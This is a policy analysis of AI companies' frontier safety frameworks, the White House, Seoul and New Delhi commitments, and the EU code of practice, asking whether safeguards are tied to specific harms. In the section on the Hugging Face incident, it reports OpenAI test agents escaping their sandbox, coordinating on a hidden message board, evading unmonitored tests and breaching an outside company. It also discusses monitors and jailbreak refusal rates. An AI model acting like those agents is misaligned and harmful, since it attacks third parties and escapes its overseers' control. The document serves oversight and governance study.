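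The word used in the framework was "halt", which is stronger than "slow". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, notes that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

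It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise, because the framework doesn't specify whether a model counts as Critical when OpenAI merely can't rule it out, or whether small training runs count as "further development". OpenAI wrote another framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI explains that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had. By that practice, the halt should have begun on August 7, unless OpenAI had already specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could reply that the controls it announced that day were the standard, but the announcement doesn't identify them as such.

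OpenAI also decided to replace the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the rewrite was in progress and that most of the existing text dated from 2023. But OpenAI later judged Astra by the old text. When OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases at the end of September, it was still working on a framework to turn them into rules.

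#### The September designation

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

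This evidence closely fits the threshold, though it covers only a browser and an operating system, while the definition refers to "many" critical systems. OpenAI made a cautious inference from a few hard targets to many.

It then described two routes to harm and what the safeguards had to do about each.

| Route to harm | What the safeguards must do | Main test results published on September 1 |
|---|---|---|
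| Malicious people use Astra | Robustly prevent them from developing attacks on unknown flaws in critical systems, or from attacking hardened targets | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% |
| Astra takes harmful actions that nobody authorised | Rapidly detect and contain those actions, as a second layer behind good alignment | Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems in a test where GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time |

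These links between harm and safeguard are better than those in the 2025 framework, but the evidence only partly matches the requirements. The 91.5% figure measures the model's own refusals. Classifiers and account monitoring can also stop attackers, which could lower the share who succeed, but repeated attempts could raise it. OpenAI set no minimum score, so readers can't tell whether 85% would have delayed the release.

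The requirement in the second row concerns detection and containment, but the test measured whether Astra misbehaves. OpenAI described the monitoring that would stop unauthorised actions but did not publish how many it catches or how fast. Its closest evidence was retrospective testing, which led it to believe that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

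OpenAI restarted the large training run on August 28, four days before it designated Astra Critical. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI released the model on September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning.

The threshold worked well because it was definite enough that OpenAI had to acknowledge publicly that a model might have crossed it, and the acknowledgement had negative consequences. The missing safeguards were a bigger problem, because OpenAI had to write its requirements while their absence was holding up a finished product and its largest training run. It could have written some of them earlier. The 2025 framework already distinguished malicious users from misaligned models, and nothing in the middle column of the table depends on having seen Astra. But OpenAI designed the test in the second row using what it had learned in July.

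### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had described part of this danger more than a year before it occurred, warning in its 2025 framework that a model might get past monitoring or sandboxes (isolated computing environments). *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the company at the time for featuring model misalignment inside the company prominently, but called the proposed safeguards inadequate.

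The framework tied those safeguards to "large-scale internal deployment", meaning use of the model by the company itself. Testing came under separate rules. To measure a model's full ability, OpenAI called for the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is sensible, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals, but it puts the least restrained version of a model in the test environment, which the framework did not treat as a place where harm could begin. OpenAI could choose to cover a model during development, but only if its forecasts suggested a severe risk.

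The 2025 revision had also moved long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, from the tracked categories to the research categories. OpenAI said it did this because the threat model wasn't mature enough. The only remaining link to safeguards was a required report on misalignment if a model reached High or Critical in any tracked category.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, came closer. Its loss-of-control category includes acts that would amount to theft or extortion if a person committed them, as well as a model evading its developer's controls. But OpenAI applied the framework to models it had released, and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Neither framework describes a scenario in which a model under test attacks an outside company.

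The engineers who ran the tests had a third list. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI designed the test environment's controls to address uncontrolled network traffic, contact with prohibited destinations, and poor visibility into what a model was doing on the network. The list covers events on a network, but not whom they might hurt or the possibility that agents in separate tests would cooperate.

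Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI's agents then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, over several days in July 2026, coordinating the hack on an unsanctioned message board.

#### Why nobody was monitoring the test

OpenAI had a suitable safeguard, a system that checks a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the riskiest because they combined capable models with access to tools and sensitive systems. Constantin reported a blunter explanation from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who said the company had underestimated what the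 model could do.

Both explanations concern the threat model. OpenAI decided where to monitor based on where a capable model could reach something valuable, and it assumed that a sandboxed test was not such a place. The need for an accurate measurement doesn't explain the gap in monitoring, because a monitor that only watches would leave the score unchanged, even though a filter that blocks answers would spoil a test of hacking ability.

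OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) estimates that the company's current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at spotting such behaviour.

An alert might not have been enough anyway. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, two weeks before the breach, a security tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. According to the OpenAI technical report, staff traced the activity to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test. After the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the company repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity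 tests on July 7, before the leaders in charge of the response knew how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure to act on several warnings.

So the company had no monitor on the tests and no rule for how to respond to an alarm. To someone who thinks of a test as harmless, an agent probing the network during a hacking test seems to be doing its job. If the threat model had included escape from a test, the staff on call would have known that the probing was an early step in a harm.

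#### What OpenAI changed

After the July 19 alert that finally exposed the agents' activity, OpenAI stopped the tests, and within a week it had shut down the research model responsible for most of the breach. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are now expected to pause the activity. Under a rule like this, staff would probably have stopped the test after the June alarm, because they had already confirmed that the activity was real.

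OpenAI also changed its assumptions about attackers. In its technical report, it warns other organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and to expect agents that share discoveries and build on each other's progress. But Forlini reports that the company described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

The incident shows why a threat model should include the setting, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework does. OpenAI had named the cause (a model that evades its controls) and had a safeguard for it, but had specified the wrong settings for that safeguard.

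The breach also exposes a drawback of defining only very severe harm. It fell far below OpenAI's bar for severe harm, so a strict reader could conclude that the framework did not require OpenAI to prevent it. Yet the same steps might have caused severe harm if the target had been a hospital network or a power company. A company that wants a high bar for severity can still list the early steps it intends to stop, regardless of how much damage they cause in a given case.

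### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic had difficulty with the threshold itself. In March 2025, it had split its threshold for automated research into two levels. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic had to write its case about misalignment if a model crossed the lower level.

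In February 2026, Anthropic had to rely on more subjective judgement than it liked to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. That threshold is less concrete than it sounds, because a junior researcher does many things, and a model may be far better than a person at some and unreliable at others. Someone has to decide how much unreliability is compatible with "fully automate", because no test score can settle it.

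Despite the doubt, Anthropic published its report on sabotage risk. OpenAI did something similar in August when it acted because it couldn't rule out an ability. This is a good way to handle an uncertain threshold if the safeguard is easy enough to apply early. Halting development is a much greater sacrifice than publishing a report, so a company has a stronger incentive to decide that the threshold is still some way off.

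Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold in version 3 of its policy. The new one referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. Readers soon noticed that this could mean doubling either the pace at which models improve or the productivity of the people improving them. In April, Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1.

The difference could easily decide whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of a normal year's progress comes from researchers' work and half from additional computing power. If AI doubles the researchers' productivity and computing power grows as usual, progress is only 1.5 times its normal pace (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1). The model has then crossed the threshold if it refers to researchers' productivity, but is well short of it if it refers to overall progress.

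Anthropic said the clarification did not significantly change the policy. That is fair if Anthropic had always intended the first meaning, but a reader of version 3.0 could have reached a different conclusion about the same model.

A clear account of the harm would have shown which meaning was right. If the fear is that rapid progress will upset the international balance of power, the overall pace matters, whether the gains come from better research or more chips. The model's share of the work matters if the fear is that a misaligned model could sabotage research that staff no longer check. The older policy used its research threshold to trigger a case about misalignment, so it addressed the second fear. Version 3 gives sabotage its own threshold, which makes overall pace the natural meaning for automated research.

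Applying the clearer definition still requires judgement, because Anthropic must estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help, which nobody can observe. The clear wording at least lets Anthropic and its outside reviewers argue about the same quantity.

### xAI's draft thresholds

xAI published a draft of its framework before the final version of August 2025. The draft contained thresholds, one of the company's models exceeded them, and the final text left them out, as Stelling and colleagues report. The final version has other limits, including the cap on answers to restricted questions.

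A company can have a good reason to drop a threshold. Models sometimes reach a test score that once seemed alarming without becoming much more dangerous, because the test turns out to measure something easier than its designers thought. In the invented ransomware case, the threshold was completing half of a set of malware tasks. If a new model completed 60% of them, the company could install the filter, or it could show that gangs using the model still succeeded in only 2% of their attacks, the same rate as without AI, and argue for a higher threshold. Either response would keep the link between the threshold and the harm.

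Deleting the threshold does neither, and outsiders can't tell whether the company has learned something about the risk or has decided to accept more of it. Deleting it when a model reaches it is worse, because a threshold has no practical effect before then and so has never constrained the company. OpenAI handled Astra better. It announced the crossing and applied the old text, even though it was already planning a new one.

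### Revisions that weakened or sharpened commitments

Stelling and colleagues treat the xAI change as one of several revisions that weakened frameworks. Anthropic's and OpenAI's change logs contain more examples, as well as some revisions that made a commitment more exact.

| Revision | Company's reason | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024: time between tests doubles to six months | Avoid rushed, lower-quality tests | Weaker |
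| OpenAI, April 2025: nuclear and radiological weapons move to the research categories | Nobody can fully study them without classified information | Weaker |
| OpenAI, April 2025: safety drills get lower priority | Continuous testing of safeguards is more durable | Depends on the testing |
| Anthropic, May 2025: security standard excludes all sophisticated insiders, where it had excluded only the most sophisticated ones working for a state | Theft by insiders adds little to the main threat | Weaker, with an argument from the threat model |
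| Anthropic, April 2026: "doubling" refers to the pace of AI progress | Readers found the wording ambiguous | Sharper |
| Anthropic, May 2026: new threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Track the threat model of concern better | Sharper |

Anthropic missed its three-month testing deadline by three days, then extended the deadline to six months. Its reason is plausible, since hurried testers may fail to draw out a model's full ability. But models can improve a lot in six months, and the company didn't explain which dangerous abilities could safely go unmeasured for that long.

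OpenAI's 2025 revision also set out when the company may lower its safeguards in response to a competitor. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions make the exception easier to enforce than a general right to adjust safeguards.

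The insider exclusion is the most defensible of the weaker revisions, because Anthropic based its argument for it on its threat model. Anthropic gave critics much less reasoning to evaluate for the longer testing interval.

The best counterexample to the pattern of weakening is version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2026, which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons to fit the threat model more closely. The threshold now in force specifies an expert, a team and an outcome, so evaluators can design a test around them, and critics can argue that the team is too large or the outcome too extreme. Anthropic disclosed no missed deadline or unfavorable test result that the revision could have served to excuse. The minimum safeguards did not become equally specific.

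Readers can find these changes because both companies keep change logs. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its smaller revisions, including 2.2, 3.1 and 3.3, but its policy page lists none for version 3.0, the comprehensive rewrite in which it gave up its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic explained its reasons for the rewrite separately, but readers must compare the two texts line by line to see exactly which commitments it dropped.

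## Do commitments made to governments name the harms?

Governments have mostly used companies' commitments to secure a list of precautions, or a promise that each company will identify the harms itself. These commitments would be a good place to specify which harms companies must guard against, because they are harder to change than a company's own framework. A company can rewrite its framework whenever it is willing to face the criticism, but the government also has the text of any commitment made to it.

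### The eight White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The table draws on the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

| Commitment | Harm named | What would count as keeping it |
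|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses) | Weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication, bias and discrimination | Internal and outside tests of each major public release, with "significant attention" to every listed area |
| Sharing information | Dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards, in general terms | Joining or founding a forum on safety standards; companies need only "work toward" the sharing itself |
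| Protecting model weights | Insider threats and "unsanctioned release", with no consequence | Access only for staff who need it, a programme to detect insider threats, secure storage |
| Rewarding outside reports of flaws | "Unsafe behaviors" | A bounty, contest or prize that covers AI systems |
| Marking AI-generated media | None, though deception is the obvious concern | Watermarks or records of origin, and a tool that recognises the company's own output |
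| Public reporting | Unfairness and bias, as examples of societal risks | A report on each significant new public model, with test results and limitations |
| Research on societal risks | Bias, discrimination, loss of privacy, unspecified harm to children | Unclear |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | None that AI causes | Support for research on problems such as cancer and climate change, and for education |

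The red-teaming commitment is the most specific about harm. It also covers part of how harm could happen, since companies must examine how a model could lower the barriers to making or acquiring a weapon and how it could help people find and exploit software flaws. Because the commitment lists risks, outsiders can identify exactly which ones a company's record doesn't cover. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked the companies' records and gave Amazon no credit for covering the listed risks, because it found no evidence that Amazon had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use.

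But the red-teaming commitment covers only testing. A company could find that its model would help ransomware gangs break into hospitals, report the result and release the model unchanged without breaking this commitment. The introduction to the commitments refers to a duty to make products safe before release, but none of the eight commitments says when a company must hold a model back.

"Protecting children" appears in a list of general aims, alongside advancing privacy and empowering safety teams. It could mean preventing people from using a model to make sexual abuse imagery, or preventing harm to young children who talk to a chatbot. These harms have different causes and need different safeguards. Wang and colleagues gave Meta credit for working with two child protection organisations, although they noted that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.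 The commitment doesn't name a harm, so almost any helpful step counts towards it, and they could hardly have withheld credit.

The commitment on model weights mentions insiders but doesn't specify which outsiders might steal a model or what they would do with it. A competitor might copy the model to save on research. A criminal group could run it without filters, and a foreign intelligence service might want it for both purposes. Security that stops a criminal group may not stop an intelligence service.

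Under the White House commitments, companies should treat unreleased model weights as core intellectual property, with an insider-threat programme that matches the protection of their most valuable trade secrets. This ties security to a model's commercial value to its owner rather than to the harm a thief could do with it. Very capable models are usually valuable, so the two often go together, but a company that guards its trade secrets poorly could guard a dangerous model just as poorly and argue that it had kept the commitment.

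The scope has a similar flaw, because it depends on how powerful a model is compared with others and could exclude a model that is very good at one dangerous task. Where the July text refers to particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than the best at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. According to Wang and colleagues, the White House changed this in September to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

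### Scoring promises that have no pass mark

The White House had not said what conduct would satisfy any of the commitments, so Wang and colleagues had to create a test before they could assess all 16 signatories. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the commitments, and wrote criteria for each one. To meet the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and publish evidence that the team had adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

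The scores are based only on what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024. The average was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%.

Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 76%. They call this substantial agreement, which seems generous, because two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such questions. They attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. A company and its critics are unlikely to agree more often than two members of the same team who were developing the criteria together.

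#### The 17% for weight security

Companies scored lowest on average for protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results because their text and charts score Palantir differently. They write that eleven companies, including Palantir, scored zero and that none got full marks. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google each met one, for a total of 8 out of 48, or 17%. Their charts show Palantir meeting all three, which would raise the total to 11 out of 48, or 22.9%.

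A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public document good enough to prove that a company had kept its promise, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything of this kind, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. For example, describing how they detect disloyal staff would help those staff avoid detection. Some of the companies that scored zero also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to steal.

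Still, the need for secrecy doesn't fully explain the gaps in disclosure. For each of the three security indicators, at least one company published enough to earn the point, and Wang and colleagues reasonably infer that others could say more without helping thieves. For example, a company can confirm that it has an insider programme without explaining how it works.

A commitment can score well and be easy to verify without specifying a harm. Marking AI-generated media had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or images, including Anthropic, got full marks automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%, still the highest for any commitment. This commitment also has one of the most definite deliverables, since anyone can check whether a company offers a tool that recognises its own images. But the White House never specified the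 fraud or political deception that the tool might prevent.

The scores also don't show that the commitments changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Checking this would require knowing what each company did before it signed, and the White House set up no way to collect that information.

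### Seoul: each company chooses its own harms

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, have almost the opposite structure. Their text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, refers throughout to "severe risks" but never mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or any other particular harm. It sets out what companies must do about whichever harms they choose:

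- Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.
- Explain how they chose the thresholds, and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk.
- Describe how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds.
- Continue only if they judge that the residual risk would stay below the thresholds, and otherwise not develop or deploy the model at all.

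These items cover most of the chain from harm to residual risk. The second is particularly useful because a company that gives a specific example of an intolerable situation has to say something about who does what to whom. The fourth sets a condition for holding a model back, which the White House commitments lack.

There are good reasons to let companies choose which harms to cover. They know their models best, and a list that governments wrote in 2024 might have omitted AI agents that break out of a test and attack another company. But this choice lets companies keep the same commitment while guarding against very different harms. For example, OpenAI and xAI set very different bars for severe harm, and Cohere concentrates on the everyday harms its customers face. The Seoul text says that companies should define their thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments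 "as appropriate", but it doesn't make anyone responsible for deciding whether a threshold is too high.

Governments were more specific about their own task. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions help with building biological and chemical weapons as one of these risks. If the nations had agreed on thresholds before the companies wrote their frameworks, readers could now compare the frameworks against a common standard.

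#### Who has published a framework

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. This promise is the easiest part of the commitments to check because it specifies a document and a deadline. The undated list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for all twenty companies that have signed.

| Status | Companies |
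|---|---|
| Framework published | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI |
| Related document only | IBM (a summary of its governance practices), Samsung (a safety framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026. Four of the six companies in the last row, including Mistral, were among the original sixteen, so they have missed the deadline by well over a year.

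A company can publish a framework without meeting the other terms. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. This isn't automatically a breach, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. But under the same text, "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Stelling and colleagues gave low marks for measurable thresholds, which suggests that most of the frameworks fall short of this. Cohere's framework was also the only one in which METR found no conditions for halting either development or deployment.

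Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the fullest frameworks, make their own promises to stop depend partly on what their competitors do. The Seoul text makes no such exception, but the companies could point to its opening paragraph, which allows their approaches to evolve with the science if they explain the changes publicly. If that clause also covers the promise to stop, the Seoul text mainly commits them to explaining what they change.

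### The Hiroshima code and the later summits

The G7 published a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of its Hiroshima process. Its eleven commitments cover subjects such as risk management, data protection and transparency. The code's list of risks closely follows the White House red-teaming list, including the point about lower barriers to making weapons, so it is about as specific on harm. Wang and colleagues point out that companies did not sign the code in the way they signed the White House commitments.

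The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a voluntary reporting framework in which companies answer the same questions about how they apply the code. This could make the zeros less ambiguous, because a company that leaves an answer blank has at least seen the question. But the questions have no pass mark, and each company still describes its safeguards in its own words.

The Paris summit produced no comparable set of safety commitments from companies. The next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, put even less emphasis on danger. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

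At India's AI Impact Summit, companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. According to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*, the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several Indian developers, and the commitments aimed to better measure how people use AI in the economy and to evaluate AI systems across languages and cultures. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) calls them safety commitments, but neither is about a particular harm. The closest they come is the effect of AI on jobs, one of the subjects that the Indian government hopes the usage data will inform.

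The second aim could still help with safety if companies tested their safeguards in several languages, because a filter that blocks a request for malicious code in English may miss the same request in Tamil. But a company could also meet the commitment by testing only how well its model translates or answers questions.

### The 2026 White House accord

In August 2026, weeks after AI agents had breached other companies' systems, the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI).

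*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other three. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, which are similar to the risk areas of 2023.

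One provision is more exact because it names the model as the actor and unauthorised access as the event: companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects it to the testing incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed. The provision is also unusually easy to test, because a single break-in would show that a company had failed, and the victim could report it without the company's help.

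The provision's main ambiguity is whose intentions count. If a ransomware gang persuades a model to break into a hospital, the gang intended the access and the developer did not. Under a narrow reading, the provision covers only models that act on their own. A broader reading would make the developer responsible for every jailbreak that leads to an attack, which is a far larger promise than any company has made in its framework.

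In December, the six companies agreed on dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
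| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

These commitments are easy to verify, but they concern who does the checking and when it starts. The auditor must be in place a month before the standards. That order could be useful if the auditor helps the company notice harms that its draft standards omit. But a company can also hire an auditor before either of them knows what the audit will measure, and the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The standards are internal, so each company will again decide what its controls must achieve.

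The accord is voluntary, and Trump called it morally binding. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compares six ways of governing AI, including the EU's AI Act and American rules for medical devices, and considers AI laboratories' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. Weak enforcement makes precise wording more important, because where nobody can impose a fine, the main penalty for breaking a promise is public criticism, and critics need to show that the company broke it.

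### Which commitments name a route

The table sorts the commitments by how much they reveal about the harm.

| What the text names | Commitments |
|---|---|
| A risk area and part of a route | White House 2023: red-teaming. The Hiroshima code's list of risks. The 2026 accord: hacking by models |
| A risk area only | White House 2023: public reporting, research on societal risks. The 2026 accord: biosecurity and chemical threats |
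| Part of a route, without the harm it leads to | White House 2023: protecting model weights |
| Neither | White House 2023: sharing information, rewarding reports of flaws, marking AI-generated media, helping with society's challenges. Seoul. New Delhi |

No entry in the table says how much damage would be too much. The Seoul text comes closest, by requiring each company to decide.

The commitments that describe harms most fully also tend to require the least action. The red-teaming commitment has the longest list of dangers but only requires companies to test for them. At Seoul, companies promised not to build a model whose risks they couldn't control. This is the strongest promise any of them has made to a government, but the text names no dangers. The accord's provision on hacking is a partial exception because it names an event and requires companies to prevent it.

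A government could fix much of this by combining texts that companies have already signed. For each danger on the 2023 list, it could require the specific example, the threshold and the promise to stop that companies accepted at Seoul. Companies would still set the thresholds, but they would have to cover every danger on the list.

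## Do laws, codes and draft standards require safeguards to be tied to harms?

A law could require each company to show which harm each safeguard is for, which voluntary promises leave open, but none of the main laws, codes or draft standards goes quite that far. The European Union's code of practice comes closest, because it covers most of the steps from identifying a harm to assessing the residual risk. American state laws mostly require companies to write a framework and follow it. Most technical standards describe a process that any organisation could use for almost any AI system.

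### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks that are specific to very advanced models and could spread widely through the EU market. Providers can meet this duty by following the voluntary code of practice or in some other way. The code's safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

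The duties have applied since August 2025, but the EU's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

A signatory must go through these steps before it puts a model on the market:

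1. Identify the systemic risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for others, including risks to public health and fundamental rights.
2. Write scenarios for each risk, showing how it could occur.
3. Model the pathways to harm, test the model, and estimate the probability and severity of the harm.
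4. Compare the results with acceptance criteria set in advance, leaving a safety margin.
5. If any risk is unacceptable, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The company may proceed only once the risks are acceptable.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that these steps inform each other. For example, the risk modelling should inform test design, and the test results should inform the estimates. This makes the code much better than a list of precautions, because a company that skips the scenarios has no proper basis for the later steps.

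The criteria in step 4 are also stricter than those in many company frameworks. For the four compulsory risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. It must also justify how using these tiers keeps the risk acceptable. Stelling and colleagues gave most companies very low marks for this kind of justification. The rule for proceeding also has no exception for a competitor's dangerous model, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks have one.

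The code is less strict about estimates. A company may express a risk as a score such as "moderate", and decides how many scenarios to write and in how much detail. The code also doesn't specify how much damage would be unacceptable. Its descriptions of the compulsory risks refer to "significantly" lowering barriers for attackers, the kind of wording Murray and colleagues criticised in forecasts.

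#### Can a signatory leave a safeguard untied?

A signatory could probably comply without tying particular safeguards to particular scenarios. The code requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate", which includes being robust enough against people who try to get around them. The signatory must send the AI Office a report describing all of its safety mitigations, how they meet this standard and what their limits are. The report doesn't have to state which scenario each mitigation addresses or which step of that scenario it interrupts.

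Suppose the company in the invented ransomware case signs the code. It writes a scenario in which a criminal gang attacks a hospital, sets a tier that a model reaches by completing half of the malware tasks, and finds that its model has passed that tier. It installs the filter, trains the model to refuse, and limits access to vetted users. In its report, the company could describe all three safeguards, give evidence that they resist jailbreaks, and conclude that the cyber risk is now "moderate" and acceptable. Readers of the report might not learn that the filter does nothing to stop a gang that has stolen the model.

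Three other provisions make such a report harder to defend:

- The code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A safeguard that addresses no identified risk would be hard to call necessary, so this works a little like the Common Criteria's ban on spurious requirements.
- The company must test its safeguards more thoroughly when its decision depends more on them. To apply this rule sensibly, staff need to know which safeguards the argument for each risk depends on.
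- The report must compare the risk with the safeguards in place against the risk from the model at its full ability. In the ransomware case, this would be the comparison between $20.8 million and $40 million a year, although the company could express it in words.

The code therefore requires a company to trace each risk to a decision that the risk is acceptable, but not to trace each safeguard to a harm. Tracing risks matters more, because a missing safeguard is usually more dangerous than a redundant one. But a company could meet the requirement with a single judgement about a whole set of safeguards, which would not show whether one of them provides most of the protection.

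The code's requirement that signatories use risk modelling methods that are at least state of the art could gradually close this gap. If the best companies match safeguards to scenarios, the AI Office could expect the others to do the same. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) presents the code's rule on modelling alongside company practice. It describes how Anthropic first maps the actors, attack pathways and harms to judge whether a model is near a threshold, then separately maps the threats that its deployment safeguards must withstand. The AI Office could cite this practice as evidence that matching safeguards to scenarios is feasible.

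#### A security goal that names the attacker

The code is more exact about theft. Each signatory must define a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its security measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders and non-state attackers from outside the company. The glossary defines the outside attackers as roughly equivalent to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million. They already have substantial attack infrastructure but no access to the company.

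This definition is precise enough to test. A company could hire a team of that size, give it that budget and see whether it can reach the model's weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework does not specify such a thief, and the 2023 White House commitments specify only insiders.

The code also gives an objective for each security measure it lists. For example, email filtering is meant to reduce the risk of social engineering. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. The company must explain to the AI Office how its measures meet the Security Goal, so an inspector can trace each measure to its objective and to the kind of attacker it is meant to stop.

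The goal specifies who might steal the model but not what they would do with it, so the link to harm is still missing. The company must consider the model's capabilities when it sets the goal, but this brings in the harm only indirectly. Stating the harm directly would be more useful, because the choice of safeguards depends on it. A company that fears a thief will post the weights online needs to prevent even a single theft, while one that mainly fears sustained use by a hostile state might also work on detecting that use.

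The code ties sandboxes to too narrow a harm, the risk that a model will copy its own weights out of the company. The code's categories of cyber offence and loss of control are broad enough to include an escape like the Hugging Face breach, but a company that designed its sandbox only to stop weights from leaving might miss an attack on outside systems.

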